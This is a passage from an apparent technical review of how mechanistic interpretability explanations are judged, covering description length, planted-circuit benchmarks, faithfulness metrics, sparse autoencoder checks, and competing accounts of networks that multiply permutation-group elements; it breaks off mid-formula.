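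They also prove that compression always satisfies the criterion if the code gives shorter descriptions to components that people find easier to interpret. The proof doesn't show how to build such a code, and the code in their example doesn't meet this condition. They justify the general approach with a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. The hope that shorter descriptions will be readable depends on that conjecture, but their theorems don't.

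### Activations, parameters or computation

Bushnaq and colleagues shorten descriptions of a network's parameters, whereas the autoencoder studies shorten descriptions of the activations those parameters produce. Their method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents that each read one direction in the incoming activations and write one direction out, and it is designed to use as few of them as possible on each input. In their language model, 9,972 subcomponents remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

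An explanation that uses few active components isn't necessarily a good one. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every training example, built only to give the right output on that example. It needs just one component per input and fits perfectly, but it is a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works or what it does on new inputs. They exclude it by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of the unneeded components is fully or partly ablated. The lookup table fails this test because its components interfere with one another when several are present.

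The shorter description is also less accurate. The intact model had a loss of 2.71, while the model with only the needed subcomponents had a loss of 2.94, a level the intact model had reached after 12 percent of its training. Deliberately chosen ablations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents did more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the divergence from the model's original predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, since a thorough search can exploit small, random effects of inactive parts, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

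Bushnaq and colleagues used an explicit measure of description length to group subcomponents that work together. Each use of a group adds log₂ k bits to identify it among k groups, plus an amount proportional to the group's size, weighted by a setting called α. With about 10,000 groups, merging two subcomponents that the network uses equally often is worthwhile for α up to 6.6 if they occur together half the time, and up to about 60 if they do so 90 percent of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually interpretable.

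They also doubt that parameters are the right thing to describe. A researcher ultimately wants a short account of the computation, meaning the nonlinear steps that turn inputs into outputs, and a description with few parameters may not provide one. For example, a single subcomponent can combine two unrelated mechanisms that operate on different inputs. Writing it down takes no more numbers than writing down a subcomponent with one mechanism, but explaining it takes more words. Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty for subcomponents that the network uses very often, which favors splitting such combinations, but they know of no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

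### Usefulness, prediction and truth

Researchers who recommend short explanations may mean that they are easier for people to use, that they predict new cases better, or that networks actually compute in ways that can be described briefly in the languages we use. The evidence for each claim is different.

The idea that shorter descriptions are easier to use has some support from practice, but little from direct tests. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged their stroke features by eye and proposed description length partly to avoid costly human ratings. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that longer causal graphs are harder to understand, but their own results show that a shorter description need not be easier to interpret. They compared their method with transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate a layer. With each method's standard training, their method lost less accuracy for a given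 number of active parts, but those parts were about as interpretable as the transcoders' features.

Simpler hypotheses should predict better because few hypotheses have short descriptions, so one of them is less likely to fit the data by luck. At most 1,024 hypotheses can have 10-bit descriptions. If a false hypothesis has an even chance of matching each of 20 yes-or-no outcomes, it has about a one in a million chance of matching all 20. The chance that any of the 1,024 does so is therefore at most about one in a thousand. With 20-bit descriptions there can be about a million hypotheses, and one could easily match all 20 outcomes by luck. This argument works for any code chosen in advance, even one that gives short descriptions to hypotheses people find ugly. It therefore supports choosing from a small set of hypotheses, but doesn't show that nature or training favours what people consider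 simple.

Yang and colleagues provide experimental evidence, though their study treats networks as models of data and doesn't test explanations of networks. They encoded the labels of a set of photographs block by block, using a network trained only on the earlier blocks. They then subtracted the bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. The difference, called regret, estimates how much information the network had to absorb from the labels. Networks that absorbed less tended to generalise better. On two standard sets of photographs, regret had correlations of 0.9 or higher with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether this kind of reasoning holds for very large networks. Researchers could test explanations in a similar way, by writing an explanation from some inputs and counting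 the corrections it needs on the next ones.

The claim that networks really compute in short ways has the weakest support. Ayonrinde and colleagues hypothesize that autoencoders compress activations well because the features that generated the activations are sparse. In a test by Fel and colleagues on artificial data built from known curved shapes, blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of each shape's variation, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 percent. The researchers generated the data to fit the blocks' assumptions, so the test shows only that a method can find structure that matches its assumptions. The 205 subcomponents per position are evidence from a real network, but the method that found them searches for descriptions with few active parts.

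Gauderis and colleagues also cite a theorem that networks of moderate size can approximate any function that breaks down into a manageable number of small steps, which includes everything a computer can calculate efficiently. The theorem doesn't show that training produces a network that follows those steps. A "manageable" number of steps in this sense may also still be too many for a person to read.

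Some networks clearly don't compute in the shortest way. The shortest account of the behaviour of Hadad and colleagues' six-component network is "it copies the input y", but this leaves out the components that cancel each other. GPT-2's backup heads are a less artificial example, since a full account of them is longer than an account of the heads that normally perform the task. Training lowers the loss, and unless researchers add a penalty for complexity, it doesn't directly push the network to remove parts that do no harm.

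## Trying the measures on networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can build whole transformers that run a known algorithm, similar to the hand-built graphs that exposed weaknesses in causal scrubbing. They can then test how other measures rate true and false explanations of these transformers. If a false explanation scores higher than a true one under some measure, a high score on that measure is weak evidence that an explanation of any other network is true.

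### Planting a mechanism

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into transformer weights without training. One program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer marks every "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Researchers know what each component does because the compiler built it from the program.

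Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have weights and activations that are mostly 0, and they never store several features in overlapping directions. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to imitate compiled ones. They assigned each step of the compiled program to a component of the new network. During training, they copied a component's activation from one input into a run on another, did the same with the matching step in the compiled network, and penalised any difference between the two networks' outputs.

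That procedure alone doesn't constrain components without an assigned step. If one of three components is assigned to compute 3x + 2, the other two could still add x and subtract it again. The output would always be correct, and every swap in the assigned component would have the right effect, but the network would contain activity that isn't part of the program. Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations in the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output, which rules out the cancelling pair. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

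### Scoring a circuit against the planted one

A component in both the proposed circuit and the planted circuit is a true positive. A false positive is in the proposed circuit only, a false negative is in the planted circuit only, and a true negative is in neither. The true positive rate is the share of planted components that the proposed circuit includes. The false positive rate is the share of components outside the planted circuit that the proposed circuit includes.

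A circuit can do badly on these counts and still be very faithful. Suppose a network of 20 components reports whether a string contains a fault, and 8 of them form the planted circuit. One component reads the string, two do a first check, four do a second, and the last reports a fault if either check finds one. Of 100 test strings, 50 are faulty. Each check finds 48 of the faulty strings, and the two checks miss different ones. With all 20 components ablated, the network always reports "no fault" and is right for 50 of the strings.

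| Proposed circuit | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, first check, reporter | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0.96 |
| All planted components except the reporter, plus one other | 7 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

The first circuit gives 98 correct answers, so its faithfulness is (98 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.96, although it contains only half the planted components. It also passes the necessity test, because ablating the reader and the reporter disables the network. It would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because removing the first check from both the circuit and the network reduces the circuit's correct answers to 50 while the network still gives 98. The second circuit contains seven of the eight planted components, but its faithfulness is 0 because nothing reaches the output without the reporter.

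Real circuits show the second pattern too. *PAHQ* (2025) cites work by Hanna and colleagues in which circuits that shared 90 percent of their nodes with a human-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0 or 51 percent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports their conclusion that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness. But the human-found circuits may be wrong, so these figures don't show how either measure relates to the truth.

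### Faithfulness-guided searches on InterpBench

Most discovery methods rank connections and keep those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true and the false positive rate. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods in this way on 16 of their networks. One of them, ACDC, searches directly for a faithful circuit by discarding connections whose signals can be replaced with little effect on the output. It clearly beat node-based subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask. A randomly chosen ACDC result would be better than a randomly chosen probing result about 74 percent of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by people, had shown no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching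 (EAP), which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version called EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

A search guided by faithfulness can find much of a planted circuit, but the more faithful of two good candidates isn't necessarily closer to the planted one. The closest test of this is by Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, they used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary language models. They made rival circuits of equal size by swapping some of the reference circuit's parts for parts outside it, and also collected circuits from four discovery methods. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the intact network's. On a second set, they resampled everything outside the circuit and counted how often the circuit gave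 the same answer as the intact network, except in one language-model task, where they counted correct answers. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the more faithful one did worse on the second set.

| Pairs of discovered circuits | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench networks | 8.7% misranked | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| Language models | 18.0% misranked | 27.6% | 41.2% |

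Many of the mistakes under resampling are small. Among the altered InterpBench circuits, choosing the wrong circuit from a misranked pair lowered agreement with the network by a median of about half a percentage point under resampling and nearly 14 points under zero ablation. In one network, zero ablation ranked an altered circuit above the planted one in 72 percent of comparisons, and the agreement of those altered circuits with the network was 61 points lower on average.

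Agreement under resampling is itself a form of faithfulness, so strictly speaking Geng and colleagues found that two faithfulness measures disagree. Agreement generally fell as they replaced more of the planted circuit, but the planted circuits didn't have the highest agreement. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the network's answers more often, on average, than the planted circuit of the same size, and on the tenth they tied. The margin was never more than 2.5 points. Part of it may arise because Geng and colleagues count every outgoing connection of a planted component, useful or not. Even so, a researcher who chose the best-scoring circuit would usually have passed over the planted one.

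Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the ablation, which gives the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact network's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs they found a restoration that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that the surrounding signals can determine a ranking, but not that researchers would know in advance which signals to restore.

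### Planted roles and planted features

A planted program also fixes what each component is supposed to compute, so researchers can test an explanation's account of what the components do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits with one of five roles and a short description. They then gave language models the circuits and had them form hypotheses about each component, test these by intervening on it, and revise any that failed. The best model chose the right role for 79 percent of components, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common role. Descriptions were harder to get right, and the four models' average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they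 had observed, and more often went wrong later, through incomplete tests, code errors or unresolved hypotheses.

Methods for finding features can be tested similarly, on artificial activations built from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations as sums of about 20 features from a dictionary of 3,200, then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, all four captured about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that one type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction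 by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones.

Other scores vary in reliability. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on data with 16,384 planted features and compared three common scores with how closely the learned features matched the planted ones. Sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few features, tracked this match fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the autoencoders had room to learn. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about 0 at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

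### Untrained networks as a control

Researchers can also test a method on an untrained network. If the method explains that network as convincingly as it explains a trained one, the explanation's score isn't evidence of a learned mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper describes a similar result in a language model with random weights, where a simple classifier could use the activations to predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

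In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, training them on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it and then try to recognise from the description where the feature was active. In many settings, trained and randomised models had similar scores, particularly the larger models. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each token fresh random noise every time it appeared.

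Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves, so the autoencoder's features may correctly describe a very simple computation in the randomised models. The score also didn't capture that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of word fragments in trained models, but usually stayed tied to one or a few in randomised models.

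Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed its feature directions or activation patterns at random, or kept them close to their random starting values. On a real language model, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

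Some methods do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads features directly from a model's individual activation dimensions. In untrained versions of two models, none of 175 features reached the paper's threshold, and in an untrained version of a third model, 11 did. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

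The control is hard to apply to circuits because an untrained model has no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John", so the intact and baseline scores are nearly equal and normalised faithfulness is unstable. Researchers can instead test whether a circuit reproduces the untrained network's outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes circuit discovery among the methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends comparing the result for a trained network with results for randomised copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. The paper calls this test a low bar, since a false explanation of a trained network can easily beat explanations of random ones.

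Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size, as Gao and Gao did, has the same limitation. *MechRL* (2026) combines this comparison with a necessity test and a count of how many components from published circuits the new circuit recovers. In the example with the two checks, the half-complete circuit would pass both the comparison and the necessity test, and only the count could reveal the omission.

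### From planted to natural networks

Gupta and colleagues present InterpBench as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find circuits in small networks with one task each won't find them in large language models. The argument is reasonable, but a method can also fail because of how researchers planted the circuit. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their planted networks, possibly because they had trained them until every swap on the validation inputs worked perfectly. The small gradients could explain why EAP did badly. A failure is more worrying when its cause, such as the altered inputs that ablation produces, also occurs in natural networks.

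A measure's success on planted networks transfers less well to natural ones than its failure does, because planting removes some of what makes natural networks difficult. Training penalises a planted network if its output doesn't change as the program predicts after a swap, so it would penalise a backup head that restored the original answer, as some do in GPT-2. Resampling also misranked the circuits discovered in Geng and colleagues' language models about twice as often as those in the planted networks, although the tasks and models differ in other ways.

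The planted description may not be the only correct one either. Suppose researchers train a network to check whether each of two numbers is greater than 3 and to answer yes if either is. The component assigned to the first check could copy the first number if a later component does the comparing. Every swap would still have the predicted effect, so the network would pass training even though the label "checks the first number" would be false. Compiled networks avoid this problem because the compiler sets the weights directly. Gupta and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own circuits. Components outside the circuits had no effect under mean ablation but did under zero ablation, which may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

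Artificial features, like Fel and colleagues' curved shapes, can favor the method being tested. Korznikov and colleagues built their data from sparse sums of fixed directions, as did Chanin. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find this structure, so a failure on such data is more informative than a success. Even modest changes to the artificial data can affect the results. Across variants of the same artificial model, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal score and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

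## Two explanations of networks that multiply group elements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper opens with a dispute about small networks that researchers trained to multiply group elements, without planting a mechanism. Two teams reached incompatible conclusions about this kind of network, even though mathematicians understand the task completely and a computer can run such a network on every possible input in a few seconds.

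### The task

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of things. Swapping the first two letters of ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Together, the two swaps move the first letter to the end and the other two forward one place. This rearrangement is also a permutation, called the product of the two swaps. Doing the swaps in the other order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters.

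A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. One element must change nothing, every element must have an element that undoes it, and combining three elements in a given order must give the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. The 120 permutations of five things form a group called S5. The network receives two of these permutations, x and y, as arbitrary labels that don't show how they rearrange the five things. It has to pick the product xy from the 120 elements, where xy means applying y first and then x. There are 14,400 possible input pairs.

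The networks in the dispute have one hidden layer. Each neuron has a left weight for every possible x and a right weight for every possible y. It adds the two weights for its input and applies a ReLU, which turns negative sums into 0. It then multiplies the result by an output weight for each candidate answer z:

score(z) = bias(z) + sum over neurons of output(z) × ReLU[left(x) + right(y)]

The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

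### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that these networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. One representation of S5 assigns a five-by-five matrix to each permutation. The entry in row 5, column 1, for example, is 1 if the permutation moves the contents of place 1 to place 5, and 0 otherwise. This representation splits into smaller ones because rearranging five numbers never changes their sum. Removing this constant part leaves the standard representation, which has four-by-four matrices and is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller representations.

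Their proposal, as *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, is that the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the result with each candidate z. To compare them, it takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for xy combined with the inverse of z. With the five-by-five tables, the trace counts how many things stay in place, so it is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. The evidence was that each neuron's weights were a weighted sum of the entries of a single irreducible representation.

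Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for permutations of five and six things (the groups S5 and S6) and concluded that the networks narrow down which coset contains the answer. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 permutations in S5 that leave place 1 alone. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same element of the larger group gives a coset. For example, following each of those 24 permutations with a swap of places 1 and 5 gives the 24 permutations that move the contents of place 1 to place 5. The cosets of this subgroup therefore sort all 120 permutations in S5 into five sets, according to where the contents of place 1 go.

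Stander and colleagues give an example of a neuron that tests for a single coset. Suppose it tests whether xy moves the contents of place 1 to place 5. First y moves them to some place, and they reach place 5 only if x moves the contents of that place to place 5.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left weight, if x moves this place's contents to place 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
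| Right weight, if y moves place 1's contents here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two weights add to 0 if xy is in the coset and to a nonzero number otherwise. The ReLU sets negative sums to 0, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. One of the two neurons is then active exactly when xy lies outside the coset. Their output weights are lower for candidates inside the coset, so an active neuron counts against those candidates. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place. Every wrong candidate moves something to a place where xy doesn't move it, so at least one pair of neurons counts against it, and none counts against the right answer.

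Stander and colleagues' main evidence was that neurons have nearly the same input weight for all members of a coset. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six things, and searched all the subgroups for the best match to each neuron. For more than 99.2 percent of neurons, their measure of variation within cosets relative to overall variation was below 1, and for the vast majority of these it was below one millionth.

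### Why the first evidence fitted both accounts

The neuron in the table also satisfies Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's description. The entry in row 5, column 1 of the five-by-five table has an average of 0.2 over the group. Subtracting this average gives 0.8 for permutations that move place 1's contents to place 5 and −0.2 for all others. This adjusted entry is a weighted sum of entries of the standard representation, and so are the other four entries in row 5 when adjusted the same way. The left weight is 4 times the first adjusted entry, plus 2 times the second, minus 2 times the fourth, minus 4 times the fifth. Because these multipliers add to 0, the subtracted averages cancel.

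A neuron can therefore be constant on cosets and also follow a single representation. Each team measured a real property of the weights, but neither property explains how the neurons together produce the right answer. Wu and colleagues point out that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda did not explain what the ReLUs do, and that many sets of weights would fit the coset explanation, including some that wouldn't solve the task.

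For example, suppose the left weights were 4, 4, 0, −4 and −4, with the right weights reversed to match. These weights would still be constant on cosets, follow the standard representation, and cancel whenever xy is in the coset. But they would also cancel when y moves the contents of place 1 to place 1 and x moves the contents of place 2 to place 5, even though xy is then outside the coset. If every neuron used these weights, some wrong answers would tie with the right one.

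### Wu and colleagues' account

The six permutations of three things correspond to the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, each of which permutes the corners. Wu and colleagues found similar figures in the weights of trained networks. They use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that a representation only permutes, where ρ (rho) is the usual symbol for a representation. In networks trained on the permutations of four things, the vectors formed the corners of a tetrahedron. For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place.

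In their account, each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors from the ρ-set, b and b′, and all neurons in a circuit share one further vector, a. Up to scale, the weights are:

left(x) = b · ρ(x)a

right(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′

output(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

The neuron in the table has this form, with place 5 as b and place 1 as b′. The vector a supplies the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, one for each place. The new claims are about the whole set of neurons, which must cover all 25 pairs, share the same five numbers, and have output weights that match their input weights.

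These claims are enough to explain why the correct answer scores highest. For any candidate z, there is exactly one permutation g that turns the product into z when inserted between y and x. If z is correct, g changes nothing. Otherwise, g moves the contents of some places to places with higher numbers, and z's score is lower than the correct answer's by the total of these increases. For example, if g swaps the contents of the places numbered 4 and 2, the only increase is from 2 to 4, so the shortfall is 2. This is the smallest shortfall any wrong candidate can have with these five numbers. Because the shortfall depends only on g, the gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest is the same for all 14,400 inputs.

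Both earlier observations follow from the formulas. The left and right weights are weighted sums of the entries of ρ, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda observed. The permutations y that move b′ to a given vector form a coset, and the right weight is the same for all of them, as Stander and colleagues observed. The left weights behave similarly. Conversely, Wu and colleagues prove that if a single neuron's input weights follow one irreducible representation and are constant on cosets, they must have this form.

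Neither of the earlier observations implies the other. The trace of the standard representation is a sum of matrix entries, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity permutation, so it isn't constant on cosets. Conversely, a function that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but it combines the standard representation with a constant. The coset account doesn't explain why neurons in trained networks lack this constant.

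The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai, Chan and Nanda. Their networks learned the standard representation of S5 much more often than a close relative, which multiplies the matrices of half the permutations by −1. Both use four-by-four matrices, but the smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for its relative. A full circuit therefore needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for its relative, out of the 128 in Wu and colleagues' networks. Across all the representations of S5, networks more often learn those whose smallest ρ-set has fewer vectors.

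### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the coset account and their own using compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues had tried in 2024 on networks that find the largest of four numbers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. A program takes the network's weights and a mechanistic hypothesis, and returns a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. This bound must hold even if the hypothesis is false, so a researcher can't raise it by asserting that the network is always right.

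The program works in four steps.

1. Build an idealised network whose weights match the hypothesis exactly and otherwise stay close to the real ones.
2. For each input, calculate a margin bound, which is the smallest possible lead of the right answer over any other in the idealised network.
3. For each input, calculate an error bound, which is the most that the differences between the two networks could reduce this lead.
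4. Count the inputs for which the margin bound exceeds the error bound. The real network must answer all of these correctly, so their share of the inputs is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the right answer scores at least 5 higher than every wrong answer in the idealised network. In the real network, the right answer's score could be up to 1.2 lower and a wrong answer's up to 1.5 higher, so the right answer still leads by at least 2.3. If the error bound were 6, the proof wouldn't cover this input, although the real network might still answer it correctly.

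The program also has to be faster than brute force, which runs the network on every input and finds the exact accuracy. For S5 and 128 neurons, brute force multiplies an activation by an output weight about 221 million times, once for each neuron, input pair and candidate. Under Wu and colleagues' hypothesis, the second step needs only one input, because the idealised lead is the same for all of them. A general inequality about the sizes of weights replaces most of the computation in the third step. The computation needed for the proof grows with the square of the number of group elements, while brute force grows with the cube. Like description length, this method favours explanations that compress the network, but it counts computation instead of bits.

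### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different random starting weights.

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Their account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Their account, the 55% without a known deviation | 91.7% | not reported separately |

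The guarantee was close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and 0 for most of the rest, so the average of 50.4 percent describes few of them. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found two common departures from their account. In some networks the vector a differed between neurons, and in others the neurons for some pairs were missing. Networks with the first problem also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that their training had settled on a poorer solution.

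The researchers found these departures by looking at networks where the proof had failed, so the 91.7 percent is an average over networks they chose after seeing the results. Judging by these figures, the other 45 networks contributed almost nothing to the overall average. About ten of the 55 had a guarantee below 95 percent, so either the account is incomplete for some of them too or the proof is too loose. The account held less often on other groups. Wu and colleagues found departures in 48 percent of networks trained on the permutations of four things, and in 78 percent of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five things (those that an even number of swaps can produce).

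The 0.75 seconds doesn't include the search for the explanation, so the time saved is smaller than it looks. An automated procedure assigned each neuron its representation and vectors, and the researchers ran it several times for each network and kept the version with the highest guarantee. This can't produce a false guarantee, but it adds to the computing time. Brute force is practical for networks this small anyway, and the proofs mainly serve to test the explanation.

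### What the proofs and interventions show

A guarantee near 100 percent is strong evidence that a network's weights nearly have the structure in the hypothesis, because the error bound can be small only if the real weights are close to the idealised ones. The proof doesn't test the verbal interpretation of the formulas. Wu and colleagues also offer a second interpretation, in which each circuit learns a flat boundary that separates the matrix for "no change" from all the others.

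A guarantee of 0, which Wu and colleagues call vacuous, is weak evidence against a hypothesis. To turn the coset account into a proof, they had to assume the worst about everything it doesn't specify, such as the exact output weights. The idealised networks had positive margins, but the error bounds were larger than those margins. The coset account also leaves out the bias, which is large in practice, so they trained networks without one for this test, and the guarantee was still 0. Some of the worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessary, and a cleverer proof might give a higher guarantee. Even the best proof would give a low guarantee for a true explanation that covers only part of the mechanism.

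When Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss instead of the accuracy, they got no meaningful result, even for networks that their account describes well.

Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions on trained networks. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where numbers wrap around after 52. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and 0 alone, so a network can't use cosets to narrow down an answer. The table shows averages over 128 networks of each kind.

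| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add random noise to the activations | 97.8% | 76.9% |

The interventions moved accuracy in the same direction in both kinds of network, so they don't distinguish a network that uses cosets from one that can't. Exchanging the left and right weights should harm any network trained on S5, because the order of the permutations matters. The results for signs and absolute values have another explanation. A ReLU's output is half of its input plus half of the input's absolute value. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the first halves cancel in the sum over all neurons, so replacing the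 ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles every score, and reversing both signs changes nothing. Opposite results could have refuted the coset account, but the actual results support it only weakly, because other mechanisms would produce them too.

### Two groups with the same traces

An unreviewed forum post from June 2026 approaches the original dispute differently. Its author argues that both teams relied on evidence from traces, or characters, and that this evidence is too coarse to distinguish the two explanations. The experiment therefore compares the dihedral group of rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon with the dicyclic group of the same size. Both groups have 104 elements and the same character table, but their subgroups differ.

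The author trained a small transformer 38 times on each group. On the dihedral group, it learned to answer new pairs in 35 runs, after about 20,000 passes through the training data on average. On the dicyclic group, it did so in 29 runs, after about 40,000 passes, and in six of the other nine runs it only memorised the training pairs. Neither explanation of the trained network's mechanism predicted that the dicyclic group would be harder to learn.

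The post also tests whether a simple classifier identifies cosets more accurately from the network's activations than from the representations the network uses. For both groups, the classifier was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average with the activations, and the author concludes that the coset account adds nothing to the representation account. Results were similar for small fully connected networks, the kind Stander and colleagues studied.

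This conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The classifier tested only for cosets of normal subgroups, which are the same whether the fixed element is combined on the left or the right. Apart from the trivial ones, the only normal subgroup of S5 is the group of even permutations, and Stander and colleagues' circuits mostly use other subgroups. Under Wu and colleagues' account, cosets should also add nothing, because a neuron's coset pattern is already part of its representation. The result is therefore compatible with networks that use cosets as Stander and colleagues describe.

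### A theory of what the networks learn

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask what training should produce, instead of working backwards from trained networks. They prove that, with random starting weights, each neuron almost surely ends up following a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. They also prove that each neuron's weights take the form of the representation's matrix with a vector on each side, and that the output weights match the product of the left and right weights.

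The theorem explains why Chughtai, Chan and Nanda saw one representation per neuron, and it recovers part of Wu and colleagues' formulas. It doesn't require the vectors to belong to a ρ-set, so it doesn't imply the coset pattern. It also applies to a simplified setting, in which the network squares its inputs instead of using a ReLU, trains on every possible pair, and starts with outputs close enough to 0 for He and colleagues to replace the usual loss with an approximation.

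They also work out how the neurons combine for groups in which order doesn't matter. In addition modulo 59, for example, the scores for 20 + 30 should be highest at 50, with peaks half as high at 40 (20 + 20) and 1 (30 + 30 modulo 59).

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers had a similar dispute about modular addition itself. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found a second method in very similar networks, which also place the numbers on a circle but then take the midpoint between the two inputs.

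On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. The midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the sum from which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10.

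The two methods give a candidate answer c different scores for inputs a and b, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

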